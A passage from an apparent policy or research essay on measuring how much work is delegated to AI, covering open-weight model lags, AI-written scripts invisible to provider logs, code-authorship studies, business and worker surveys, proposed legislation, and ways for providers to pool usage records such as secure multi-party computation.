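In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability. An earlier estimate was three months, or about 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists longer lags for some skills, including six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

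A four-month lag matters to a firm that wants the best available coding agent, but hardly matters to an insurer sorting claims if closed models could already do that job a year ago. The four-month lag is for the best open models of any size, many of which are too big for a personal computer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI's closed o3 scored 147.3. A model of Qwen 3.5 Flash's size takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop when compressed to four bits per parameter, as most models on the servers SentinelLABS scanned were. The margins of error on both scores are wide, but the lag for people who rely on a laptop is probably closer to a year.

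This delay could mislead a provider about trends. New kinds of delegation will often start on closed models, because at first only those models can do the work, and the provider will see them grow. Once a model that runs on the customer's own machine is good enough, the most confidential and repetitive of that work can move there. The provider's count may then fall while total delegation keeps rising.

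## Account for automations that keep running after one AI output

A customer's requests can also stop because the work no longer needs a model. Suppose an employer's staff sort 10,000 job applications a day into those worth reading and those to reject. A manager asks Claude for a script to do the sorting, tries it on a few old applications and sets it to run automatically. The script makes 3.65 million decisions in a year, but because it never calls a model, Anthropic's logs contain only the one conversation in which Claude wrote it.

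Spreadsheet formulas, database queries, scoring rules and reply templates can work the same way. A formula that flags unusual expenses keeps flagging them for as long as anyone uses the spreadsheet.

### Why repeated work leaves the logs

Running a script is much cheaper than asking a model about each case. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, tested this on 400 tasks in which software had to choose the right function and fill in its inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 used 9,600 tokens to write the code once, and running the code used none. Their results imply that calling the model each time took about 550 tokens per transaction, so the code paid for itself after about 17 transactions:

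break-even = tokens to write the code ÷ tokens saved per transaction = 9,600 ÷ 550 ≈ 17

At that rate, a model would use about 2 billion tokens to read all 3.65 million applications. A provider that measured delegation in tokens would record about 200,000 times as much delegation as it would for the script, although the same applications get sorted either way.

The token count leaves out the work of installing a script. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) notes that a script needs the right supporting software on the firm's machines, which can be hard to arrange in a large company. Some firms will keep paying for model calls instead. But firms save the most by scripting high-volume routine work, so that work is the most likely to disappear from the logs.

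Some automations still call a model for part of the job. Trooskens and colleagues also ran a test on 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned and in hundreds of different layouts. Fixed code ran the process and called the model only to read details such as the date and the total. If a firm paid its bills this way, its AI provider would see requests to read dates and totals but not the code that decides which bills to pay, even if the provider's own model had written that code.

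### When one job fills the log

Agents cause the opposite error, overcounting. If the employer has an agent rebuild its recruitment website, the agent may send the model 4,000 requests in an afternoon. A count of requests would then give that one job far more weight than the automation behind 3.65 million decisions, which took only a handful. Claude Code's calls caused a milder form of this problem in Anthropic's March report.

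The two errors can also occur one after the other at the same firm. An agent that works through a website calls the model at every step of every run, so one that collects new applications each morning in 20 steps sends 7,300 requests a year. Once the firm replaces it with a script, those requests stop, and the provider might conclude that somebody had gone back to collecting the applications by hand.

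A provider can correct for agents by linking the requests that belong to one job, but it can't correct for scripts because it never receives data on how often they run.

### What the logs show about scripts

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic used a classifier to label the main output of each chat and Cowork conversation, with more than 30 categories. About 93% of conversations produced an output. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Code and technical work, which includes apps and scripts, made up about a sixth.

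That sixth differs from the share of conversations that leave an automation running, because it includes homework and one-off code and excludes Claude Code, where programmers do much of their work. It probably also leaves out reply templates, which look like any other writing, and scoring rules that a person types into a form.

Narrower categories don't show whether an output keeps running either. About 82% of the conversations that produced database queries were for work, but a manager may run a query once to answer a question or use it in a report that updates every hour. The Decoder reports that 7% of Cowork use was for DevOps and infrastructure, which means setting up and running software systems. This work often involves scheduled scripts, but the figure doesn't show how many there were.

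Anthropic's autonomy score gives some evidence of who makes the choices inside a script. For scripts and code snippets, it was 0.53 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, a wider gap than the average for all outputs. People seem to leave more of a script's design to Claude when they use Claude Code. But the score describes only the session, which usually ends before the script is put to use. Anthropic doesn't learn whether the employer used the script, how many applications it sorts, or whether anybody looks at the ones it rejects. If a user comes back to fix a fault, Anthropic can see that the script is still in use, but a script that works well may never come up again.

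Anthropic already surveys its users and could ask how often their scripts run, but a few scripts may account for nearly all the runs, which would make a random sample unreliable. If 999 of 1,000 scripts run once and the other runs 3.65 million times, a random sample of 100 would miss the busy script nine times out of ten and give an estimate of 1,000 total runs. A sample that included it would give an estimate of about 36.5 million, ten times too high. A survey would have to seek out the busiest scripts, which probably belong to large firms.

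### How much code AI writes

Researchers can inspect public code without any provider's logs. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise Python functions written by AI and ran it on more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) dates the estimate to the end of 2024, before the current coding agents came out.

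AI's part has almost certainly grown since then. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) analysed 302,600 commits attributed to AI tools in 6,299 public projects and found a sharp rise from mid-2025. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The true figure is probably higher, because developers often commit AI's work under their own names.

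Companies report larger shares. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their code. All three companies sell AI coding tools, so they have reasons to use them heavily and to say so.

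These are shares of new code, and most firms also run a lot of old code. If a firm replaces a tenth of its code each year and AI writes 75% of the replacement, AI has written 7.5% of the firm's code after the first year. The share of decisions made by AI-written code may be different, because some code runs far more often than other code. Ten lines that sort applications may run millions of times, while ten thousand lines for a settings menu hardly run at all.

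### From code written to code in use

Much new code never reaches a user. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised. With all of these tools combined, developers made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can install. This is probably because people still have to review the changes and prepare each release, and AI has sped up those steps less.

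Commits grew 2.8 times, while releases grew only 1.3 times. A provider that assumed software in use had grown as fast as commits would therefore get an estimate more than twice as high as one based on releases.

Even released software may go unused. Before the coding agents of 2025, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. Yet the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or just harder to find.

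So not every script in a log should be counted as a running automation. But these results don't show what fraction of scripts do run, because the study leaves out software that firms build for themselves. The employer's script, for example, will never appear in an app store and has almost no audience by an app's standards, yet it decides 3.65 million applications a year.

### Is it delegation to AI?

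On one view, Claude did one task, writing the script, and ordinary software sorts the applications. If a staff programmer had written the same script, nobody would say that she sorts 10,000 applications a day. Firms have used rules like this for decades.

Trooskens and colleagues give practical reasons for treating such code differently from a model. Fixed code that makes no model calls gives the same answer every time, whereas a model may answer the same question differently on different days. A reviewer can also trace each of the code's decisions to a specific line, and the firm can test the code before using it. Several of the paper's authors work for XY.AI Labs, which sells this kind of automation, but these properties of software are familiar and not much disputed.

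It is harder to determine who decided the rule. A manager who tells Claude to reject anyone without a nursing licence has decided the rule herself, and Claude only writes it down. If she instead asks for a script that picks out suitable nurses, Claude decides what "suitable" means, and the script applies that judgment to every applicant.

Models have sometimes chosen bad rules when researchers left the choice to them. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (2023) describes a GPT-4 function that rated people between 30 and 50 as the most employable. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Rabbi, Ling and colleagues gave four models 343 tasks, such as writing the condition that selects people suited to journalism. Depending on the model, 28% to 61% of the working functions treated people differently because of a characteristic that should not have mattered, such as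 age, religion or marital status. One function accepted journalism graduates unless they were transgender.

The models in that study were old, and included GPT-3.5. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on writing functions for decisions about hiring, college admission and medical treatment. On average, 64% of the functions were biased when the models wrote them directly, and 40% when the models reasoned first. But these were all small open-weight models, so today's best models may do much better. Both studies also gave the models personal details that a careful employer would leave out. The studies show that a model can choose a rule its user wouldn't have wanted, but they don't measure how often users leave that choice to the model.

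Rabbi and colleagues found the bias by running each function on imaginary people who were identical except for one characteristic. The employer could run the same test on its script, which is an advantage over a human recruiter or a model that reads each application, but someone has to think of doing it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A recruitment manager who can't program is even less likely to look. But many firms also depend on old code whose human authors left years ago and which nobody there understands.

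Where the rule came from seems a better test of delegation than who wrote the code. Suppose the employer already had a sorting script written by a human programmer, and Claude translates it into a newer programming language. If every decision by an AI-written script counted as delegation, the translation would add 3.65 million delegated decisions a year, even though the rule and the results stayed the same.

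### How the answer changes the delegated share

To calculate the delegated share, we have to decide how to count decisions made by scripts. Suppose employers in an economy sort 10 million job applications in a year. Models read and sort 1 million of them, AI-written scripts sort 3.65 million, and people sort the other 5.35 million. Suppose also that AI chose the sorting rule for 1 million of the 3.65 million applications that scripts sort.

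| How to treat the scripts | Calculation (millions) | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software, included in the total | 1 ÷ 10 | 10% |
| Ordinary software, excluded from the total | 1 ÷ 6.35 | 16% |
| Delegation where AI chose the rule | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| Delegation in every case | 4.65 ÷ 10 | 47% |

The right choice depends partly on the question. A measure of how much sorting people no longer do should include every script that replaced people, whoever wrote it. The 20% figure is the most relevant to the worry that people are losing control of decisions, though it may be too low if managers state a rule and never find out whether the script follows it.

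It is also the hardest figure to produce, because it needs two kinds of record. Anthropic's logs may well show whether the manager stated the rule or asked Claude to choose one. The employer's recruitment system holds the number of applications the script has sorted since then, if the employer keeps that number at all.

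## Check the count against surveys and official statistics

A statistical agency can ask an employer how it sorts job applications, even if no AI company has a record of the work. The agency usually draws a probability sample, picking at random from a list of all firms or all home addresses so that each has a known chance of selection. A provider's records cover only the firms and people that chose to use its products.

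A probability sample includes people who never use AI, customers of every provider, and firms that run open-weight models on their own servers, as long as the person filling in the form knows about those models. Because users and non-users answer the same questions, the survey can measure users as a share of the whole population. A random sample of 1,000 firms gives the share that use AI to within about three percentage points, however many firms there are. The million logged tasks in the earlier example gave an estimate only about as accurate as one from 44 randomly sampled tasks.

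Surveys fall well short of measuring how much work people hand over to AI. Many of the people an agency contacts don't reply, and most questionnaires cover only whether people use AI.

### The main surveys

The largest of these surveys is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the United States Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023. The Bureau divides 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks. It now asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions during the last two weeks, and in July 2026, 22% said yes. Large firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the results released on 22 October, in which the share of firms using AI averages 40.7% among those with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49.

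*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of businesses responded to the Bureau's survey last winter. If 18% of the firms that replied used AI, the true share could be anywhere from 1.8%, if none of the others did, to 91.8%, if they all did. Neither extreme is likely, and the Bureau can adjust for the size and industry of the firms that didn't reply, because they were on its list. But it can't tell whether firms that use AI are more willing to answer than otherwise similar firms.

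Random selection still helps a great deal. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had been through its training programme for small businesses, and 86% used AI (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Owners who seek out business training are probably keener on new tools than most, so this figure may overstate AI use among small businesses generally.

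The Census Bureau also runs the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS) every two months. In March 2026 it asked workers whether they had used AI for any of 11 tasks at work, such as writing, coding and customer support. About 55% had used it for at least one, according to the bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) to ask workers a simpler question each quarter: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share answering yes rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). Each round has about 5,000 respondents aged 18 to 64, including people without jobs.

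The RPS draws its respondents from a commercial panel of about 15 million people who take surveys for money, so it isn't a probability sample. The researchers set quotas for characteristics such as age and education, then weight the answers to match official data. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results agree with government surveys on earnings, job tenure and working from home, none of which the quotas covered. But paid panel members, like those in Zou's survey, could have typical earnings and still be quicker to try a chatbot. A comparison of ChatGPT use is more reassuring, because the RPS figure is close to one from a survey that recruited people at random addresses and included some without internet access.

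Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of enterprises with at least 10 employees. The survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses at least one for any purpose. The share of firms using AI was 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports that it rose from 13.5% in 2024 to about 20% in 2025.

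One source for Britain is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms across the four countries actively use AI.

### How a new question changed the American figures

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% by September 2025. In November the Bureau began asking whether firms used AI in any of their "business functions", and the research group EIG puts the new share at 17.3%.

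Very little of that jump can have been real growth. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the old series rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or about 0.7 points every two months. If growth continued at that pace, the new wording accounts for roughly 6.6 of the 7.3 points.

On the new question alone, AI use rose by about a quarter. Joining the two series would make it look as if use more than doubled, from 10% in September 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The growth on the new question was uneven. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the overall share stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May but rose among firms with at least 20 employees.

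Multiplying the old series by 1.7 would not correct it, because the effect of the new wording varied too much across industries. By Allen's figures, the new wording raised the share of firms reporting AI use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI use under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one. The ratio of new to old results probably also changes over time, since a firm may try AI in marketing long before it uses it in production.

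Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* describes an unnamed Census economist who opposed changing the survey question because it meant starting the series again. Ramp supports the change because back-office uses matter too. Both have a point, since the old question measured the level of adoption poorly but consistently. Unlike Anthropic, which could run a new classifier on old conversations, the Bureau can't go back and ask firms about 2023. An agency that wants to change a question can give each version to half its sample for a few months, which is a small burden compared with losing a trend.

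The new wording may still miss a lot of AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) finds that European firms are five times as likely to use AI for some purpose as to use it in production. If that pattern held in the United States, the 7% of firms that used it in production in early 2025 would imply 34% using it for any purpose, about twice what the new question found. The three economists behind the RPS helped write the blog post, which suggests that a list of eight technologies reminds people of uses that a general question doesn't.

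But the same method gives 45% for October 2025, when the production figure was 10%. A three-point rise in the production figure raises the estimate by 11 points, so the estimate depends heavily on Europe's ratio applying to American firms. I would trust it as a sign that the wording matters, but not as an estimate of how many firms use AI.

### Firms and workers in the same months

A survey can count firms equally or weight them by number of employees. Weighting gives the share of workers whose employer uses AI, which is usually higher than the share of firms that use it. The choice matters in the United States, where, by Allen's figures, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees but together employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56%.

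Several surveys covered roughly the same months, including the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives. Its AI questions received 1,032 responses.

| Survey and period | What it counts | Firms counted equally | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, November 2025 to January 2026 | firms that use AI in a business function | 18% | 32% |
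| BTOS, same months | firms whose workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | firms that use any of seven kinds of AI | 69% | 78% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | firms that use large language models | 46% | 54% |
| RPS, November 2025 | workers who use generative AI for their job | not applicable | 41% of workers |

Allen thinks the mix of firms explains a considerable share of the gap between 18% in the BTOS and 78% in the executives' survey. He wrote in April, before the Bureau released the detailed results of its winter survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* now gives an employment-weighted figure of 32%, so weighting by employment closes only 14 percentage points of the 60-point gap. Respondents who didn't know whether their firms used AI don't account for the rest. About one in ten BTOS respondents answered "do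 not know", and even if all their firms used AI, the unweighted share would still be below 30%.

Other differences must therefore matter more. The executives saw a list of seven technologies, which included robotics and machine learning for data processing. Allen also points out that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use because it makes the firm look efficient.

The two 41% figures are hard to reconcile. The BTOS figure means that 41% of employees work at firms where somebody uses AI for their tasks, while the RPS figure means that 41% of workers use it themselves. Both could be right only if almost everyone at those firms used AI and almost nobody else did. The RPS also covers government staff and the self-employed, but that probably isn't enough to explain why the figures match. More likely, the people who fill in BTOS forms don't know whether their colleagues use AI, or the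 RPS panel uses AI more than most workers.

Workers use AI in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms use it in a business function, so at least 5% of firms have workers who use AI when the firm itself does not. Allen doubts that use hidden from management is still a major reason for the gaps, because so many executives report AI use. But executives can know that their firm has bought licences without knowing how workers use them.

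Worker surveys also disagree with one another. In February 2026, 38% of employed adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for tasks at work, and 43% of workers in the RPS used generative AI. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that Gallup found 50% that month, but this figure includes people who use AI only occasionally. The Census Bureau's figure a month later was 55%.

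Counting only use in the last week removes much of the disagreement between the surveys. In the Bureau's March survey, about 38% of all workers had used AI at work in the last week, after excluding the 30% of AI users who hadn't. The RPS figure for November was 35%. The shares who used it every day were even closer, at about 13% in the Bureau's survey and 12% in the RPS.

Far fewer workers say yes when a survey question is closer to delegation. Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* found that 21% of workers in September 2025 said at least some of their work was done with AI. In the RPS a month earlier, 37% used generative AI for their job.

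### From using AI to handing over work

The RPS provides the most detail about tasks. Respondents type in their occupation, and the survey shows them that occupation's ten most important tasks from O*NET, the government database that Anthropic also uses. They tick the tasks they do, then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. Among workers who read documents for technical information, 61% regularly use generative AI for that task, while 8% of those who check documents for accuracy or compliance use it for checking.

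This can help interpret a provider's logs. Bick and colleagues write the number of conversations about a task as a product:

conversations = how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × conversations per use

Editing may be common in a provider's logs because many people edit, because an unusually large share of them use AI for it, or because each edit takes many conversations. The logs show only the number of conversations, which is the product of these three factors, but a survey can estimate the first two.

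The survey and chat data don't agree well, however. Bick and colleagues compared how AI use is distributed across 332 groups of tasks in the RPS and in chat data. The correlation was 0.34 with Anthropic's data, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. They attribute this mainly to the classifiers' bias towards generic tasks, which they think arises because the classifiers don't know the user's occupation. The three chat datasets also correlate weakly with each other (0.08 to 0.38), which supports this explanation. But a few very large categories largely determine these correlations. The RPS and Anthropic's data agree better on the order of the task groups, with a rank correlation of 0.57.

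Neither source gives the delegated share. In the RPS, 34% of insurance claims and policy clerks use generative AI at work. If 100 such clerks each handled 1,000 claims a year and 34 of them used AI on ten claims each, AI would play a part in 0.3% of all claims. If those 34 used it on every claim they handled, the figure would be 34%. Even then, AI may only have explained a medical term while the clerk did the rest.

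Worker surveys can also miss the tasks that are most completely delegated. If an insurer gives all its simple claims to an AI system and keeps a few clerks for the difficult ones, those clerks may truthfully say that they never use AI. A survey of firms would count the insurer as an AI user, but it would count a firm that uses AI only for its newsletter the same way.

The BTOS has some information about depth. Of the firms that use AI, 66% say it only assists with tasks, so at most about 6% of all firms say it replaces tasks or creates new ones. Among firms that have replaced tasks, 71% have replaced only a small number. These answers probably understate delegation as defined here, because a manager whose staff approve AI-drafted letters could easily describe this as assistance, though the staff now only check the work. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues average only 1.5 hours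 of AI use a week, which suggests that their use is shallow too.

Respondents can report only the AI they know about. A clerk may not realise that the claims software uses a model to rank her files, which is why Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. The employer whose AI-written script sorts 10,000 applications a day could also answer no to the BTOS question, since it hasn't called a model in the last two weeks.

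The survey samples are also small. Each RPS round has about 3,500 workers, or an average of around 160 for each of the 22 broad occupational groups, which gives a margin of error of about seven points. The margin is wider for smaller groups. Bick and colleagues report that the share of workers using AI in personal care and service jobs went from 22% to 37% and back to 21% in three successive quarters. Actual use is unlikely to have changed that much.

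For detailed occupations, the researchers combine four survey rounds and publish any result based on at least 20 people. If only 20 claims clerks were surveyed, the 34% figure for them would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Small samples may also explain some surprising results, such as the finding that 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry workers use generative AI. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers in such occupations have more autonomy, but I think chance or an unusual set of panel members is at least as plausible an explanation. Yin and Ogut note that worker surveys are often too small for detailed occupations.

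Some survey results also arrive late. The Census Bureau publishes the main BTOS figures every two weeks, but it did not release its household data for June 2025 until 23 April 2026 (*New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*, 2026). By contrast, Anthropic had published usage data from spring 2026 by June of that year.

### What governments have changed or proposed

Most of the completed changes are to questionnaires. Besides rewording its main question, the Census Bureau asked firms extra questions about AI from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. It released the answers, which cover business functions, workers' tasks and effects on employment, on 7 May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The Bureau had asked a similar set two years earlier. Asking them on a regular schedule would make them much more useful for tracking trends.

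In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI's effect on work using data they already collect. That is quicker than starting a new survey, but it can't produce a count of delegated tasks if no existing survey asks about them. Willison reports that the Census Bureau has since come into conflict with Executive Order 14434, on "super intelligence". If the order leads to another change in the survey questions, new figures could again be hard to compare with earlier ones.

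Legislators have concentrated on jobs. In March 2025, New York added a box to the form that employers file before mass layoffs, asking whether automation was a reason. Bloomberg reported that none of the employers who filed in the first few months had ticked it. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Every quarter, large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired, or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left empty because of it.

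The New York form would not capture an insurer that hands its claims processing to AI and moves the clerks to other work. The federal bill would capture more, because it includes retraining and unfilled positions, but it still counts jobs rather than tasks. Both also depend on employers to report the cause, and few will admit replacing staff with AI if it brings bad publicity.

Firms face no such penalty in the BTOS, because the Bureau keeps individual answers confidential. When the Bureau asked last winter how AI had affected total employment over six months, 2.3% of firms said it had increased, 2.0% said it had decreased and 95.7% said it hadn't changed. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar two years earlier. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how many jobs were involved. They could also stay much the same if firms delegated a great deal of work to AI but kept their staff.

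Counting decisions would require a different kind of record, which partly exists for American mortgages. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most lenders report each application, its outcome and the name of any automated underwriting system they used to assess it. Regulators can therefore count mortgage decisions, but they can't tell from the software's name whether it uses AI or whether a loan officer followed its advice. If lenders also reported whether AI made the recommendation and whether a person reviewed it, regulators could calculate the share of mortgage decisions delegated to AI. Employers don't file anything similar for job applications.

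## Pool the records of several providers

Employers don't have to report which decisions they hand to AI, but AI companies could report some of this. Anthropic can't tell from its own logs whether a firm that uses Claude also uses ChatGPT, but someone could check if Anthropic pooled its data with OpenAI's.

Providers could contribute anything from published tables to records of individual customers. As of December 2026, no group of AI developers appears to have announced a pool for counting delegated work across their logs. Several developers have agreed to share data with the United States government, which might lead to such a pool.

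### Tables that use the same categories

In the least demanding design, each provider publishes its own tables using the same task list, period and unit. Existing tables are hard to combine. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compared AI exposure in 141 countries with country data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The comparison covered 114 countries for Claude, 88 for ChatGPT and 106 for Microsoft's data. Even where all three providers cover a country, their figures can't be added. Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, while OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT use per person and Microsoft estimates the rate of AI adoption.

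Other providers could classify tasks with O*NET, as Anthropic does, but the providers have not agreed on a shared taxonomy. They would also need to check that their classifiers label conversations the same way, since a new classifier alone can shift the results. To do this, every provider could label the same few thousand invented conversations, which would expose the differences without sharing any customer's text.

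Work on a common unit has started with billing. Costa reports that in 2026 the Linux Foundation announced a Tokenomics Foundation to extend FOCUS, a standard format for cloud bills, to tokens. Google Cloud and Microsoft are among its first supporters. The extended format could help a firm add up its spending across several providers, but a token count doesn't show how many insurance claims the models decided.

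### Totals sent to a statistical agency

Providers may be willing to tell an agency things they wouldn't publish. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, which Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced in the U.S. Senate on 30 April, would let them send usage statistics to the Department of Labor. The Secretary of Labor would set broad task categories, such as writing, coding and translation. The department would combine the submissions in a public database without naming the company behind any figure. *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Warner's office, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the supporters. The bill will expire if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

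The bill covers the distribution of interactions across categories but not the total number of interactions. If translation made up 10% of one provider's interactions and 5% of another's, the department couldn't work out the combined share without knowing how many interactions each provider had. The listed data also don't include whether a person checked the result, so they would measure use more than delegation.

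Business customers could submit data too, so a bank could report work that its provider keeps no record of. But if both reported the same loan decisions, the department would count them twice, and it couldn't find the duplicates because the bill forbids data that identify an employer.

### Why totals aren't enough

Suppose a town has 100 firms. Provider A has 60 of them as customers and provider B has 50. If all of B's customers also use A, the two providers reach 60 firms. If as few as possible use both, they reach all 100. The totals are consistent with anything in between:

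larger of n₁ and n₂ ≤ firms reached ≤ smaller of N and n₁ + n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the two customer counts and N is the number of firms in the town. To narrow the range, someone has to link the records, which means finding the entries in the two lists that refer to the same firm. If 30 firms appear in both, the answer is exact:

firms reached = n₁ + n₂ − m = 60 + 50 − 30 = 80

where m is the number in common. With more providers, researchers also need to know how many firms use each combination.

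Linking is easy to get wrong. A firm may have one account under its own name and another under a subsidiary's, and employees may sign up with private email addresses. If researchers found only 20 of the 30 shared customers, they would conclude that the providers reach 90 firms.

Linked customer lists also don't show whether both providers handled the same task. If a cheap OpenAI model fails to resolve a support ticket and a Claude model then resolves it, the providers would have to match the ticket as well as the firm to link the two attempts. The customer would probably need to attach the same reference number to both requests.

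### A shared place to run queries

Providers could put their records in a shared data clean room, like the one OpenAI used to study its users' jobs, and let researchers link records across companies. OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange Request for Proposals* already offers selected outside researchers access to approved OpenAI usage data under a confidentiality agreement, along with a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant. On the form for OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange*, researchers state whether their project needs to link that data to outside sources.

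A statistical agency would be a good host for the pooled records because its list of firms includes those with no AI provider. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026) proposes data-sharing agreements between AI companies and statistical agencies. Linking AI usage records to a nationally representative list would show which kinds of business use AI services and how heavily, and how their employment and productivity change.

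Users could also supply the links themselves. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, proposes that AI companies let people donate their chat histories to researchers. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude could donate both histories, so researchers would know that the accounts belong to the same person. But the donors would be volunteers, and people with confidential work would have good reason to refuse.

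### Computing a total without seeing the parts

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several organisations calculate a result from their combined data without revealing their own data to one another. Suppose OpenAI's models decided 600 claims last month, Anthropic's decided 500, and a university and a statistical agency each run a server.

1. OpenAI picks a random number, say 417, and sends it to the university. It sends the remainder, 183, to the agency.
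2. Anthropic splits its 500 in the same way, sending 912 to the university and −412 to the agency.
3. The university adds what it received and gets 1,329. The agency gets −229.
4. They add these two sums and get 1,100, the correct total.

Neither server has seen 600 or 500. Real systems choose the random numbers so that one piece alone reveals nothing about the original. The university and the agency could recover the original numbers by combining their pieces, so the companies have to trust that at least one of them won't.

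Employers in Boston have used this method for years to measure pay gaps. Software splits each employer's payroll data into many pieces and masks them with random numbers, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). The council, which measures the gaps every two years, receives only combined results. Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science* reports that one round covered 156,000 employees, or 14% of the area's workforce. The gap between men's and women's pay fell from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2025). Employers choose to take part, so some of that fall could come from a change in which ones did, and MPC does not correct for this selection bias.

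Massachusetts has since used the university's technology to produce the Massachusetts Workforce Data Report, which the state's Frances Perkins Workplace Equity Act requires (Boston University, *From Data to Policy*, 2025). Employers submit their data to comply with the law, and Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* says researchers and officials can see it only in aggregate. This is a useful precedent for AI providers because private companies contributed records to government statistics without having to show them to one another.

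But adding up payrolls is easier than linking customers across AI providers. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis* says that its members submit data on full-time employees, and few people have two full-time jobs. AI providers would have to deal with many customers who appear in more than one provider's records.

A related method, private set intersection, can count the customers that two providers share. Each provider scrambles its customers' identifiers with a secret key, then gives the list to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key and shuffles it. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so a firm on both lists ends up with the same code. The providers can then count the matching codes without learning which firms they belong to. Both providers must still start with the same identifier for each firm, such as a tax number.

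### Estimating the firms on neither list

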